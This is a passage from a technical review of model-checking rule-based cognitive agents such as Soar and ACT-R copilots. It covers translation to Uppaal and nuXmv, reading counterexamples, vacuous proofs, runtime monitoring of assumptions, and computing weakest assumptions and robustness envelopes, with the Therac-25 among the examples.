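Replacing "equals 80" with "is above 80" would not repair R1, because "leads to" applies to every state in which its first part holds, and the aircraft is still above 80 knots after the callout. The agent would have to keep repeating the callout, and a copilot that correctly made it once would fail the check. One solution is to add a variable, *called*, that becomes true when the agent makes the callout and stays true. The requirement is then that an airspeed of at least 80 knots leads to *called*, and that the agent never makes the callout below 80 knots.

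R4 has a more important gap. Its wording starts with an engine failure below the threshold speed, but its formula starts when the variable *abandon* is already true. Uppaal therefore proved that the callout follows the decision, but not that an engine failure leads to the decision or that the agent never decides to abandon above V1. V1 doesn't appear in any of the four formulas, so these checks don't establish where the agent's boundary for abandoning a takeoff lies.

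Two further properties would address this. An engine failure between 80 knots and V1 must lead to the abandon callout, and the agent must never make this callout above V1. These properties conflict just below V1. A reading may be 200 milliseconds old, and each rule takes up to another 100, so the aircraft may have passed V1 by the time the agent speaks. The pilot then needs time to react, and V1 is defined by the pilot's first action. A safe copilot would have to stop calling for an abandoned takeoff somewhat below V1, and the designers would have to decide how far below.

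### From Uppaal to nuXmv

For the 2021 air-taxi copilot, Bhattacharyya and colleagues wrote a new translator from Soar to nuXmv, a symbolic model checker that processes large sets of states at once.

They give no explicit reason for switching from Uppaal to nuXmv, but several are likely. *Verification of Decision Procedures Modeled in Intelligent Agents* lists difficulties with Uppaal, including variables assigned only at run time, pointers, and the lack of a "pre" operator, presumably one that refers to a variable's previous value. The 2018 team had also noticed that using one automaton per rule produces many automata, and planned to merge them. nuXmv also supports real numbers and unbounded integers, which suit an agent whose rules compare a throttle setting with 0.9.

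A counter stored as an unbounded integer can never leave its range, so nuXmv wouldn't have reported the 2018 error unless an engineer had written a property such as "the counter never exceeds 1,000". The 2021 team wrote a property of this type for the throttle, which must never exceed 1.0.

The new translator puts all the rules into one module that alternates between two states. In *start*, the model evaluates the conditions of the operators, and in *run* it applies the selected rule. For each variable, the translator writes a list of cases that determine the next value. This is how it translates the published takeoff rule:

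| Part of the Soar rule | In nuXmv |
|---|---|
| The aircraft is in the takeoff phase | `state_name = takeoff` |
| The flight mode is vertical | `state_flight-mode = vertical` |
| The throttle reading is below 0.9 | `state_io_throttle < 0.9` |
| Print the throttle value | Left out |
| Propose the takeoff operator | The next value of `state_operator_name` is `takeoff` |

The three conditions, together with the condition that the module is in *run*, form one case. If no case applies, the variable keeps its value.

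One difference between this scheme and Soar is how they choose between operators. When several cases apply, nuXmv uses the first one in the list. The translator places operators with a priority at the top and all others below them, so there are only two levels of priority. If two operators without a priority are both possible, the model always selects the one listed first, whereas Soar might choose at random or reach an impasse. The proof then covers only one of the choices that the real agent could make. Soar's *Publications* page lists a 2026 translation into PRISM, a checker for probabilistic models, which is better suited to random choices.

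Soar and the published nuXmv fragment also differ in how long a conclusion lasts. According to the Soar manual, an inference about the current state lasts only while its rule's conditions hold. Soar treats proposals the same way, so it withdraws the takeoff proposal once the throttle reaches 0.9. In the nuXmv fragment, the operator's name remains "takeoff" until another case changes it. An engineer would have to check that some other case always changes it in time.

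Assigning types can also introduce errors. Soar variables have no declared types, so the translator has to infer from the whole program whether a variable is an integer, a real number or a name. In the air-taxi project, one wrong type declaration caused every property to be reported as true, including those that should have failed.

The translated agent also has to be compared with its contract from the AGREE model, but the two do not match exactly. The contract refers to a recommended sensor, a concept the Soar agent lacks because Bhattacharyya and colleagues designed the agent and the contract in parallel. The contract also refers to previous values, which are awkward to express in nuXmv. The researchers therefore checked the closest equivalent, that the agent does not change sensors until a sensor is faulty and the pilot agrees. They acknowledge that this captures only the intent of the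 contract. The proofs of the nine team properties assume the contract as written, so strictly speaking the proof about the agent does not complete the proof about the team. The researchers suggest that future projects build the agent from the contract and keep the two consistent.

### Translating models of human thought

Besides Soar, researchers have translated ACT-R, a rule-based cognitive architecture from psychology that is both a theory of human cognition and a program for simulating it. Ganeriwala, Matsumuro and colleagues (2026) write in *Enabling Formal Verification in a Common Model of Cognition* that ACT-R was designed to model human behaviour, while Soar was inspired by it. A translated ACT-R model could therefore represent a team's human operator in the same checker as the agent.

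In *On Formal Verification of ACT-R Architectures and Models*, Langenfeld, Westphal and Podelski (2019) wanted instead to find programming errors in ACT-R models automatically, especially deadlocks, in which no rule can fire although the task is unfinished. Psychologists test a theory by writing it as an ACT-R model and comparing the model's predictions with experimental results, so a programming error can make them reject a correct theory or accept a wrong one.

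Like the 2018 translation, this one produces a Uppaal automaton for each rule and another that acts as a scheduler. It also gives each item in memory, called a chunk, its own automaton. When a rule requests a memory, every chunk is compared with the request. If several match, any of them may supply the answer, and Uppaal examines every possibility. It does the same when several rules are ready to fire. Competing rules are less of a problem here than in the Soar translations because the check doesn't depend on the order in which the rules are listed.

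Researchers need to build the automata for ACT-R itself, such as those for memory and rule selection, only once. They can then combine these with the automata for any compatible set of rules, though in 2019 they still had to translate the rules by hand. Keeping the ACT-R automata separate from the rules also makes it easy to study different assumptions about the mind. For example, deleting one edge from the chunk automaton gives a model in which people occasionally fail to recall something they know.

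The checks were fast enough for everyday use. The test model adds two numbers by counting upwards, and each chunk stores one counting fact, such as "four comes after three". With 1,000 chunks and the longest possible addition, Uppaal explored 29,931 states in about four minutes on a laptop. A version with 1,000 rules took 12 seconds. The researchers also checked a published model of how people reason about spatial relations, which has about 40 rules. Uppaal took 146 milliseconds to verify that this model had no deadlocks for any combination of two premises and a conclusion.

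The main simplification is to assume perfect memory. In ACT-R, each chunk has an activation value that depends on how often the person has used it, and a chunk with too little activation can't be recalled. Langenfeld and colleagues leave activation out and argue that errors found without it are worth removing first. This is reasonable for finding bugs, but it limits what a successful check proves. A model without deadlocks under perfect memory may still get stuck when a recall fails, so if the model represented a pilot, the proof would apply only to a pilot who never forgets a step.

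### Checking the program itself

*Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2013) avoids translating the agent by using Agent Java PathFinder, the checker for belief-desire-intention programs introduced earlier. The interpreters of these programs run in Java, and the checker runs the agent's program through all its possible executions on a modified Java virtual machine.

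Dennis and colleagues also replace the usual safety property, "always not bad", with "always, the agent believes not bad". Here "bad" is an event in the world. They argue that the usual property requires a detailed model of the world, whose assumptions tend to be hidden from users. The new property concerns only the agent's choices, given its information, so engineers need a separate analysis of the control system to establish what those choices do to the aircraft or car.

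Since the checker has no model of the world, it tries every combination of incoming information. In *Verifying Autonomous Systems*, Dennis gives the example of an agent that stops if it believes there is an obstacle and follows a path if it believes there is one. If the programmer gives these two plans the wrong priority, the agent passes three of the four combinations of beliefs and fails when it believes there is both an obstacle and a path. Dennis reports that this method typically finds mistakes about what to do when several things happen at once. A translation that simplifies priorities, as both Soar translators do, may be weakest at finding these mistakes.

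The number of input combinations grows quickly. A simple cruise control in the same work has four inputs: whether it is safe to accelerate, whether the car has reached the speed limit, whether the driver is braking, and whether the driver is accelerating. These give 16 combinations each time the car acts. Checking one property took 32 minutes and covered 4,906 states. Dennis then assumed that the driver accelerates only when it is safe and never presses both pedals at once, which reduced the check to 1,677 states and about eight minutes.

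These are assumptions about a human operator, and a further experiment showed how a proof can depend on them. The original cruise control could override a driver who accelerated when it was unsafe. Without this feature, the program no longer satisfied the property for all combinations of inputs, but it still did for the careful driver, so its proved boundary now included a condition on the driver's behaviour. Dennis ran the changed program in a motorway simulation where the driver could accelerate at any time. A monitor built from the same description of the driver used in the proof detected when the driver broke the assumption.

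Checking an agent's program directly is slow. Checking the cruise control took about 0.4 seconds per state, and checking the longest ACT-R addition took less than 0.01 seconds per state. The comparison is rough because the programs and computers differ, but Dennis and colleagues also describe program checking as typically much slower than ordinary model checking.

Another limitation is that the checker's language for properties can express "eventually" but not "within ten seconds". When Dennis and her co-workers studied convoys of self-driving vehicles, they wanted to know whether a vehicle could join within a certain time. They checked the logic of the joining procedure in the agent's program, but to check the timing they had to build simplified automata in Uppaal, which left out the program's handling of unexpected messages. Someone therefore has to compare this separate timing model with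 the program.

The direct method might work for Soar, since the 2018 team ran its copilot in a Java version of Soar, but the checker would then have to explore the whole Soar interpreter along with the 15 rules. Agent Java PathFinder is efficient partly because its developers adapted it to their own interpreters.

### Whether the model matches the program

For a property that must hold on every run, a translation is safe if the model includes every run of the program, because a proof about the model then applies to the program. Extra runs in the model only make the proved boundary too cautious. If the model leaves out runs, the proved boundary can be wider than the actual one, because the program may fail on a run that the checker never examined.

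None of the three translations comes with a proof that it is safe in this sense.

| Approach | How the agent becomes a model | Main omissions | Evidence of faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soar to Uppaal, 2018 | Automatically, for part of Soar | Ten types of preference, subgoals, arithmetic, learning | Stated as a condition of the algorithm, without proof |
| Soar to nuXmv, 2021 | Automatically | More than two levels of priority, learning | No proof; the team corrected errors as it found them |
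| ACT-R to Uppaal, 2019 | Rules by hand, architecture built once | Activation of memories | Stated as a relation between the models, without proof |
| Direct checking | Not needed for the agent | Effects in the world, exact times | The checker runs the actual program |

The 2018 paper states, without proof, that each automaton's runs contain all the behaviour of its rule. This is the right condition, but it would have to hold for all the rules together, including when they compete to be selected. Langenfeld and colleagues come closer by comparing their automata with an earlier mathematical description of ACT-R and explaining which states correspond. They then state, also without proof, that each path of the ACT-R program refines a path of their model.

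Proving that a translation of Soar is faithful would first require an exact definition of Soar. *A Specification of the Soar Cognitive Architecture in Z* (Milnes, 1992) describes all of Soar's sixth version in Z, a specification language based on set theory. The 2018 team's statement that frameworks such as Soar and ACT-R have no formal semantics, meaning no mathematical definition of what their programs do, therefore needs some qualification for Soar. The specification includes chunking and the handling of impasses, which are largely the parts that the translators omit. Milnes hoped it would become the standard definition of Soar, with every later change entered there first. It is very detailed, and nobody could run it to look for mistakes because Z is not an executable language. Soar has also changed since 1992, but a proof could start from an updated version of the specification.

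Ganeriwala and colleagues recently wrote three small models in both Soar and ACT-R and translated them into nuXmv by hand. One makes an agent eat when hungry and drink when thirsty, another recalls which person was in which place, and the third measures out water with two jugs. Soar's operators fitted a state machine well, while ACT-R's parallel operations needed more simplification. The researchers left out chunking and random recall, and they have not yet run the checker on the translated models. They note that the ACT-R version of the water puzzle may loop endlessly, a fault that a check for termination should find.

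Ganeriwala and colleagues found translating by hand tedious and error-prone, even for small models. Language models can do some of the work but make similar mistakes. In *Evaluating LLM Translation for Prompt-Enhanced ACT-R and Soar Models* (2026), ChatGPT translated counting models between ACT-R and Soar, and experts had to correct errors such as misplaced memory elements and invalid rule conditions. Ganeriwala's team plans to build a compiler instead. A modeller would describe the agent once, in a new high-level language, and the compiler would produce both the program that runs and the model that nuXmv checks. A fault in the compiler could still make the two differ, but a proof that the compiler is correct would cover every agent written in that language.

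## Reading counterexamples: programming errors, modelling errors and real limits

A counterexample may reveal a limit of the agent, but it may also come from a mistake in the program, the translation or the property. *Model-Based Verification* (Lewis, Comella-Dorda and colleagues, 2001), a guide from the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, lists three possible causes: an error in the claim (the property as written in logic), an error in the model, and a potential defect in the system. The guide is meant for finding defects, so anyone looking for an operating boundary needs a fourth category for runs in which nobody made a mistake but the agent met conditions it was not designed for.

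### Sorting a counterexample

Engineers can separate mistakes from limits by asking three questions in order:

1. Could the run happen in the world? An engineer goes through it step by step and asks whether the aircraft, the sensors and the pilot could behave this way, and whether the real program would respond as the model does. If not, the environment model or the translation needs correcting.
2. Did the agent break its own specification? If so, the program contains an error, and the programmers correct it.
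3. Was the specification wrong? The agent may have done exactly what its contract requires, with a result that no designer wanted. Or the property may demand something the team doesn't need. The designers then correct the contract or the property.

A counterexample shows a condition the agent was not designed to handle if the run is possible, the agent followed its specification, and the specification is what the designers intended. The designers can then change the design to handle the condition, or record it as a limit.

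The silent pilot in the 2025 analysis is a case of this sort. Pilots sometimes fail to answer, and the agent followed its rule, which existed because the designers wanted the pilot to decide. Ganeriwala and colleagues chose to redesign the agent so that it switches sensors by itself after five seconds. For the counter overflow of 2018, the designers could reset the counter before it overflows or state in the manual how long the copilot can wait.

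Simplified models often produce impossible runs. Lewis and colleagues give the example of a traffic light reduced to two states, "red" and "go". The model needs a step from "go" to "go", presumably because the real light passes through green and yellow. The checker then reports that the light may stay on "go" forever, which the real light never does. To catch such errors early, they recommend starting with simple claims whose answers the engineers already know. For a screen saver, the engineers might check that it appears after some minutes without input and never appears together with a critical alarm. Checking the first few claims often reveals mistakes in the model rather than flaws in the system. After any further simplification, the engineers should recheck all the earlier claims.

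Judging whether a run is possible, and whether the designers intended the result, takes knowledge of the field. Lewis and colleagues therefore suggest presenting the run to engineers and users and logging each potential defect, if possible with a note on how certain it is. For a limit, the entry should also name the property that fails and the condition under which it fails, since both belong in the pilot's manual.

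### Nine findings in the air-taxi copilot

Bhattacharyya and colleagues ran 24 queries for the unreliable-sensor scenario and 26 for the aborted landing. The sensor queries took between 6 and 67 execution steps and the landing queries between 44 and 140, probably because the aircraft has to fly for a while before it can abort a landing. Some queries checked whether the aircraft reaches a certain state, such as an altitude above 10,000. Others checked whether values always stay in range, or covered normal operation, fault handling, or the response to an event. For example, the agent must mark a sensor as unreliable when the GPS error exceeds the limit.

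The study lists nine findings from the whole process, which included the team model and the translation as well as these queries.

| Type of error | Finding |
|---|---|
| Agent design | The agent had no rule for the pilot's "agree" or "disagree" |
| Agent design | The agent missed the pilot's selection after an aborted landing |
| Agent design | The throttle conditions left out the value 0.9, and the throttle rose above 1.0 |
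| Agent design | The agent did not reset the abort signal after dealing with it |
| Agent design | The agent did not check that a new sensor was reliable before recommending it |
| Translation | The translator included Soar's "superstate", which the model did not need |
| Translation | The translator declared some real-number variables as integers |
| Agent's requirements | Misplaced parentheses changed how the agent selects the recommended sensor |
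| Pilot's "requirements" | The pilot selected a landing option one step after the options were ready, which was too late |

The throttle error is a programming mistake. The rules covered readings below and above 0.9, but not 0.9 itself. Testers could easily miss this in a simulator, where successive readings may skip the exact value.

The missing rule for "agree" and "disagree" is harder to classify. The agent lacked the rule because a Java program that connects Soar to the flight simulator handled the pilot's answer. The complete system may therefore have responded correctly even though the Soar agent did not. But the translator converts only the Soar rules, so the proof does not cover what the Java program does. For a similar reason, the team moved the check for sensor errors from Java into Soar and left only the calculations in Java.

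The missing reliability check matters only when all three sensors disagree. The agent never counts exactly one sensor as reliable, so when GPS is unreliable, the other two are either both reliable or both unreliable. If both are reliable, the agent can safely recommend either. If all three disagree, the contract requires the active sensor to stay the same, but the agent may recommend a switch from one unreliable sensor to another. This is a programming error because the contract covers the case. If the contract had not covered it and the designers had accepted that omission, the same run would have shown a limit of the agent, which is dependable only while at least two sensors agree.

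Missing parentheses can make a requirement wrong. Suppose the agent should recommend a switch if "GPS is unreliable and (lidar or the inertial unit is reliable)". Without the parentheses, most logical languages group the "and" first, so the agent would have to recommend a switch whenever the inertial unit is reliable, even if GPS works perfectly. An agent that obeyed this requirement would pass a check against it, even though it would recommend switches when it shouldn't.

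The late landing choice concerns what the designers expect of the pilot. They could make the model consistent by expecting the pilot to choose one step earlier, but that would not make real pilots faster. If a slower choice would cause trouble in flight, the correction replaces a visible failure with an assumption about the pilot, which belongs in the log as a limit.

All nine findings are correctable errors in the program, the translation or the requirements, not operating limits. The 2021 study therefore shows that formal verification is good at finding mistakes, but it offers little evidence about whether the method can find boundaries. Engineers still have to correct such errors first, because a boundary computed from a faulty model would be wrong.

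### Loose and tight environment models

The environment model strongly affects which counterexamples appear. Without their aircraft model, Bhattacharyya and colleagues obtained two runs that are harder to judge than they look, one with full throttle at altitude zero and one with sensor errors that vanished before diagnosis.

An engineer who accepted the first run as realistic would record a false limit, that the agent cannot be relied on to climb. The run is impossible with a healthy aircraft, but an overloaded aircraft, or one with a failing engine, might well stay on the ground at full throttle. Restoring the link between throttle and altitude removes the false limit, but the proof then no longer covers what the agent does when the aircraft fails to respond. The designers should write down the assumption that the aircraft responds normally, because the proof depends on it.

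The second run is even harder to rule out, because an air taxi flies between tall buildings, where GPS errors may come and go within moments. A brief error may do no harm, but if the property requires a warning for every error, an error that ends before the agent can diagnose it reveals a real limit. Designers could replace the tight assumption with a weaker one, that each error lasts at least as long as the agent needs to diagnose it. This would exclude fewer flights and make the limit explicit.

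It seems best to begin with a loose model, which makes few assumptions. If a property holds in that model, it also holds under any additional assumptions, so the engineers don't need to add any. If it fails, they can add one assumption to rule out each impossible run and note the reason. They should leave out any assumption that no impossible run justifies.

However, loose models can take a lot of time and memory to check. Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues (2021) measured this on the cruise control program from Dennis's work in *Towards a Holistic Approach to Verification and Validation of Autonomous Cognitive Systems*. Without assumptions, checking one property covered 7,378 states and took about 12 minutes. With two assumptions, it covered 2,947 states and took four and a half minutes. They also checked an agent that drives a simulated Mars rover between four points. Without assumptions,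 the checker ran out of memory, and with nine it finished in 51 seconds. Engineers therefore have a strong reason to add assumptions, whether or not those assumptions are true.

One of the two cruise control assumptions, that the car reaches the speed limit only after the *driver* has accelerated, is doubtful. Ferrando and colleagues justify it by observing that a car has to accelerate to reach the limit. But their program accelerates by itself when the road is clear, as cruise control should, so the car can reach the limit without the driver touching the pedal. The faster check left out all these trips, although they are among the most ordinary.

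### Proofs that hold for the wrong reason

A successful proof can also be misleading. In the air-taxi copilot model, a wrong type declaration for the air brake made every property provable. Bhattacharyya and colleagues don't explain how, but a contradiction in the model would have this effect. If the model declared the air brake to be a whole number but its rules required the next value to be 0.5, no next state could satisfy both conditions, so the model would have no complete runs. Any statement about all runs would then be true, because there would be no run to violate it. The checker would confirm both that the throttle always stays below 1.0 and that it always stays above 1.0, and the agent would appear to have no operating boundary.

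A property can also be trivially true in a model with many runs. For example, the 2018 formula about the callout at exactly 80 knots requires nothing if the speed skips that value. *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010) gives the original name for this problem as "antecedent failure", and researchers now call it vacuity. *LASA* (2025), a paper on verifying chip designs, gives the usual definition: a model M satisfies a formula φ vacuously if φ is true in M and some part of φ does not affect the result.

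The formula "always, if p, then eventually q" can express the requirement that every GPS error (p) is eventually followed by a warning (q). To test whether q matters, an engineer can replace it with "false". Since "eventually false" can never be true, the new formula means "p never happens". If the checker proves it, the model contains no GPS errors, and the original proof doesn't show that the system ever gives a warning. According to *Bounded Loops* (2026), Beer and colleagues in 2001 published an efficient way to detect vacuity, and commercial model checkers now routinely include such a test.

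Engineers can also use several simple checks:

- Claim something absurd, such as "the throttle is always below zero". If the checker proves it, the model is broken. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026), which deals with translating mathematics into machine-checked form, describes a similar test that replaces the conclusion of a theorem with a meaningless one and sees whether the proof still works. The researchers added it after finding contradictory assumptions in a statement that an earlier review had judged to be a faithful translation.
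- Try to refute the assumptions. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) describes a tool that looks for sets of assumptions that cannot all hold, such as "x is below zero" and "x is above zero". For contracts, AGREE offers a related test called realizability analysis, which looks for conflicts among the requirements on one component.
- Claim that the triggering event never happens, for example "the GPS error never exceeds the limit", and hope that the claim fails. The counterexample is then a run in which the event occurs. Lewis and colleagues recommend this way of phrasing the question because a checker that merely confirms that an event is possible may not show how.

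Checking an absurd claim would probably have exposed the air-brake error immediately. It would not have exposed the problem with the 80-knot formula, because that model had ordinary runs in which the aircraft took off. Checking the claim that the airspeed never equals 80 would have exposed that problem if the model's speeds skipped 80. The air-taxi team noticed its type errors because properties were proved immediately. This is a useful warning sign, but it depends on someone questioning a quick proof.

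### Testing the assumptions at run time

Passing all these checks shows that the assumptions are consistent, but they may still be false of the real aircraft. Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, express the connection as a formula:

(m, x ⊨ Ĝ) ∧ (u ⊨ A) ⇒ (w, e ⊨ G)

Here m is the model, x is the data used to build or check it, w is the real system, and e is its environment. The symbol u stands for all four together, and ⊨ means "satisfies". If the model has the guarantee Ĝ and the assumption A holds, the real system has the corresponding guarantee G. If A fails, the proof remains correct but no longer applies to the real system.

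Li and colleagues collected 423 assumptions from 104 papers on systems that combine software with physical parts. Only 8.5% of the labels they assigned to these assumptions concerned sensing and perception, and they concluded that many analyses take accurate sensors for granted. Assumptions about human behaviour were also rare, partly because the survey left out research on human interaction. A human-agent team such as the air-taxi crew depends heavily on both sensing and human behaviour.

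Some assumptions are easy to monitor while the system runs. Ferrando and colleagues generate both the environment model and a monitor from one description of the assumptions, which engineers write in a language close to ordinary English. An assumption can state that one belief holds only while another does, that one event precedes another, or that an action has a certain effect. The monitor checks the agent's actions and the beliefs that arrive from its sensors, and reports any event that the description does not allow at that point. Checking an event took about 0.5 milliseconds on average for the car and 0.68 for the rover, and this time did not grow during the trip. Such a monitor should also expose the doubtful assumption about the speed limit the first time the car reaches the limit on its own. Ferrando and colleagues have not yet proved that the generated environment model matches the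 description, so the model and the monitor may still differ.

Monitors are worse at detecting that something did not happen. One assumption about the rover was that its camera mast opens on command. When Ferrando and colleagues made the mast fail, the monitor reported nothing until the agent gave its next command, to turn the wheels. If the agent had waited for the mast to open, the monitor would never have reported the failure.

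A pilot who doesn't answer creates the same difficulty. In *Towards Partial Monitoring*, Ferrando and Cardoso (2021) call a property non-monitorable if a monitor cannot verify it at run time, and show how to build monitors that check such properties partially. "The pilot eventually answers every warning" is a typical example, because no finite stretch of flight can prove it true or false. If the property includes a deadline for each answer, the monitor can report a violation as soon as a deadline passes without one.

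The report is useful only if it leads to a response. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends specifying, for each monitored assumption, the signal and how often to read it, the threshold, the response and its deadline, and who has the authority to resolve the problem. In the automatic sensor switch of 2025, the signal is the pilot's input, the threshold is five seconds without input, and the response is to change sensors. Designers also have to decide which violations matter. Ferrando and colleagues point out that a driver who presses both pedals violates an assumption but may not be in danger.

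A monitor can sometimes draw conclusions about events it cannot observe. *Exploiting Assumptions for Effective Monitoring of Real-Time Properties under Partial Observability* (Cimatti, Grosen and colleagues, 2024) presents a monitor with four possible verdicts: the property holds, the property fails, the observations contradict the assumptions, or the answer is still unknown. To make the paper's abstract example concrete, suppose a sensor tests itself, and no hidden fault can occur in the ten seconds after a passed test. The sensor passes tests at 0 seconds, between 6 and 7 seconds, and between 15 and 16 seconds. After 16 seconds, the monitor can conclude that the first 20 seconds are free of faults, because the three periods overlap.

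This conclusion depends on the assumption about the tests. If a hidden fault did occur two seconds after a passed test, the monitor would still report no fault, since nothing it observes contradicts the assumption. The same applies to any monitor that receives the agent's beliefs instead of the facts behind them. In the air taxi, if lidar and the inertial unit drifted together, a monitor that compares the three sensors would miss the drift, as the agent would. Detecting it would require an independent source of position, such as a radio beacon or a pilot who looks out of the window and recognises the street below.

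## Computing the whole boundary instead of single failures

A counterexample is a single point outside the operating boundary, while a successful proof establishes a region inside it, made up of everything the environment model allows. The proof doesn't show how far the guarantee extends beyond that region. For the air-taxi copilot, the 2021 proof covers pilots who answer every alert one step later, and the 2025 counterexample shows that the team fails if the pilot misses one answer. Neither result covers a pilot who answers twice, or who answers before there is an alert. The designers could add each of these behaviours to the model and check again, but they would have to think of every one themselves.

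Knowing the largest set of environment behaviours under which the property holds would be more useful than finding single failures. This set is the whole boundary for that property, as far as the model is correct. By computing it, engineers can work out what they need to assume about the pilot, instead of following the usual procedure of making an assumption and checking whether it is enough.

### Weakest assumptions

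Giannakopoulou, Păsăreanu and Barringer (2002), in *Assumption Generation for Software Component Verification*, showed how to calculate this for a software component. They worked on autonomous software at NASA's Ames Research Center, where engineers often have to check a component without knowing its surroundings. Checking it against an environment that may do anything is too pessimistic, and finding a suitable assumption by hand takes several attempts. Their method gives one of three results:

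- The property holds in every environment.
- The component can violate the property in every environment.
- The property holds in some environments, and the method produces an assumption that describes exactly those.

Researchers call this the weakest assumption, because it forbids only what it has to. W is the weakest assumption of a machine M for a property P if, for every environment E′,

M ‖ E′ ⊨ P  if and only if  E′ ⊨ W.

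Here M ‖ E′ is the machine and the environment running together, and ⊨ means "satisfies". The "only if" means that the property can fail in any environment that breaks W, whereas it may still hold in an environment that breaks an ordinary assumption an engineer wrote by hand.

Their example is a program, the writer, that shares a variable with its environment. A lock protects the variable, and the writer always takes the lock before using it. The property is that the writer and the environment never use the variable at the same time. The method finds the weakest assumption as follows:

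1. Combine the writer, the lock and the property into one model, with an error state for violations. Hide the writer's own actions, because the environment can't control them.
2. Treat a state as an error if hidden actions alone can lead from it to the error state. For example, if the environment uses the variable without the lock, the writer may take the lock and use the variable too. Nothing the environment does can rule this out, so the mistake has already happened.
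3. If the same sequence of environment actions may or may not lead to an error, treat it as an error.
4. Allow every action in which the component would never take part, since it can do no harm. Then delete the error state and all steps into it.

The remaining assumption is that the environment uses the variable only while it holds the lock. Giannakopoulou and colleagues compare this to a game in which the system tries to reach the error state and the environment tries to prevent it. The weakest assumption contains all the environment's winning strategies.

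They also suggest using the assumption as a monitor after deployment. The monitors of Ferrando and colleagues report a driver who presses both pedals even if there is no danger. A monitor built from the weakest assumption would avoid this because it reports only behaviour after which the property can fail.

### Deviations and the Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a radiation therapy machine whose design flaw caused overdoses, several of them fatal. It could treat patients with an electron beam or with X-rays. The X-ray mode used a current about 100 times higher, so the machine had to put a protective part in the beam's path first. In *A Behavioral Notion of Robustness for Software Systems*, Zhang, Garlan and Kang (2020) modelled a similar machine with three components: the interface, a beam setter that switches between modes, and the protective part, which they call the spreader. The property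 is that the machine never delivers an X-ray beam while the spreader is out of place.

The environment is the therapist, who should press X or E to choose the mode, Enter to confirm it, and B to fire the beam. With this environment model, a model checker proves the property. But the interface also has an Up key for going back, which the expected task doesn't include. Suppose the therapist chooses X-rays by mistake and corrects it:

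| Key | What the therapist intends | Spreader | Beam setter |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | Choose a mode (by mistake, X-rays) | In place | X-ray |
| Up | Go back | In place | X-ray |
| E | Choose the electron beam | Out of place | Switching, still X-ray |
| Enter | Confirm | Out of place | Still X-ray |
| B | Fire the electron beam | Out of place | Still X-ray |

If the therapist notices the mistake and corrects it in the obvious way, but presses B before the beam setter has finished, the patient receives the X-ray beam without the spreader. According to Zhang, Garlan and Kang, this corresponds to one of the failures behind the fatal overdoses.

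An ordinary model checker can find this sequence if the therapist may press any key at any time. The new step is to compute all the departures from the expected task that the machine tolerates. Let beh(E) be the set of action sequences that the expected environment E can produce. A deviation is a sequence outside beh(E). The machine is robust against a set of deviations δ if the property still holds when the environment can produce everything in beh(E) and everything in δ. The robustness of the machine, Δ(M, E, P), is the largest such set. The weakest assumption makes it easy to define:

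Δ(M, E, P) = beh(W) \ beh(E)

In words, it is everything the weakest assumption allows, minus what the designers expected anyway.

This set can be infinite, so the tool groups the sequences. Two deviations are in the same group if they leave the expected task at the same state and by the same action, and the shortest one represents the group. For example, "X, B" represents all sequences in which the therapist chooses X-rays and then forgets to press Enter. The interface ignores B at this point, so the mistake is harmless. The 2020 definition left out sequences with ignored actions. *Behavioral Robustness of Software System Designs* (Zhang, 2024) includes them, which seems right for a human-agent team, because the human operator can safely make these mistakes.

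The tool can also explain a deviation as a human error, using Bolton and colleagues' task models and error generation. Kang (2021), in *The Role of Environmental Deviations in Engineering Robust Systems*, writes each such error as a pair of patterns, one expected and one erroneous. If the expected sequence is s₁ a s₂, omitting action a gives s₁ s₂, and repeating it gives s₁ a a s₂. In the overdose sequence, the error is a "commission" (an action performed under the wrong condition) just before Up.

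In the redesigned machine, the therapist can fire the beam only after the beam setter has finished switching. To compare the designs, Zhang, Garlan and Kang computed the deviations that the new machine tolerates and the old one does not. The tool took just under a second and returned three groups of deviations, one of them represented by X, Up, E, Enter, B. They found no deviations that the old machine tolerates and the new one does not, so the redesign introduced no new dangerous deviations. An ordinary check of the new machine might have returned a different counterexample, and the designers could not have told from it whether they had fixed the old problem.

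If a system tolerates surprisingly many deviations, the property being checked may be too weak. The same researchers compared two network protocols and expected the simpler one to tolerate no faults, but it tolerated corrupted control bits because the property required only that inputs and outputs alternate, whatever the bits were. For the more robust protocol, the tool found 107 groups of tolerated deviations and could explain 99 of them as lost, duplicated or corrupted messages. In the other eight, the sender received acknowledgements that the receiver had never sent, a fault nobody had known the protocol could tolerate. But 107 groups are too many for a manual, and the researchers admit that the grouping is sometimes too fine.

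### Why two safe sets may be unsafe together

*Safe Environmental Envelopes of Discrete Systems* (Meira-Góes, Dardik and colleagues, 2023) describes a deviation as a set of extra transitions in the environment model, because a set of sequences doesn't directly show what has changed in the environment. If Q is the set of environment states and Act the set of actions, a deviation d is a subset of Q × Act × Q. The deviated environment E_d adds the transitions in d to those of the original environment E. For a therapist, one extra transition could be "after choosing a mode, press Up and return to the choice". The therapist can then do this every time the same state recurs.

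The safe envelope of a controller C, also written Δ, is a collection of such sets. It depends on the safety property P and on a constraint P_env, which excludes deviations that are physically impossible or of no interest. Four conditions define it:

1. For every d in Δ, E_d ‖ C ⊨ P. The system stays safe.
2. For every d in Δ, E_d ⊨ P_env. The deviation is feasible.
3. Every set of transitions that is both safe and feasible is contained in some member of Δ.
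4. No member of Δ is contained in another.

The envelope therefore consists of the largest safe sets, and Meira-Góes and colleagues prove that exactly one collection of sets meets these conditions. That collection may contain several sets, as their small example shows.

The environment in this example has three states. Action *a* leads from state 1 to state 2, and action *b* leads from 2 to 3. The property allows at most two *a*'s and no *b*. The controller blocks *b*, so the original system performs one *a* and stops. Extra *b* transitions are harmless because the controller blocks them all. Extra *a* transitions are safe as long as no run contains three *a*'s, and there are three largest sets:

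| Extra *a* transitions | Longest run of *a*'s from state 1 |
|---|---|
| 3→1, 3→2, 3→3 | 1→2 (the system never reaches state 3) |
| 1→3, 2→3 | 1→2→3 |
| 1→3, 3→2 | 1→3→2 |

The transitions 2→3 and 3→2 are each safe alone, but together they form a loop, so the system can go from 1 to 2 to 3 to 2 and so on, performing *a* forever. No single largest safe set of transitions exists, because any set containing both would be unsafe.

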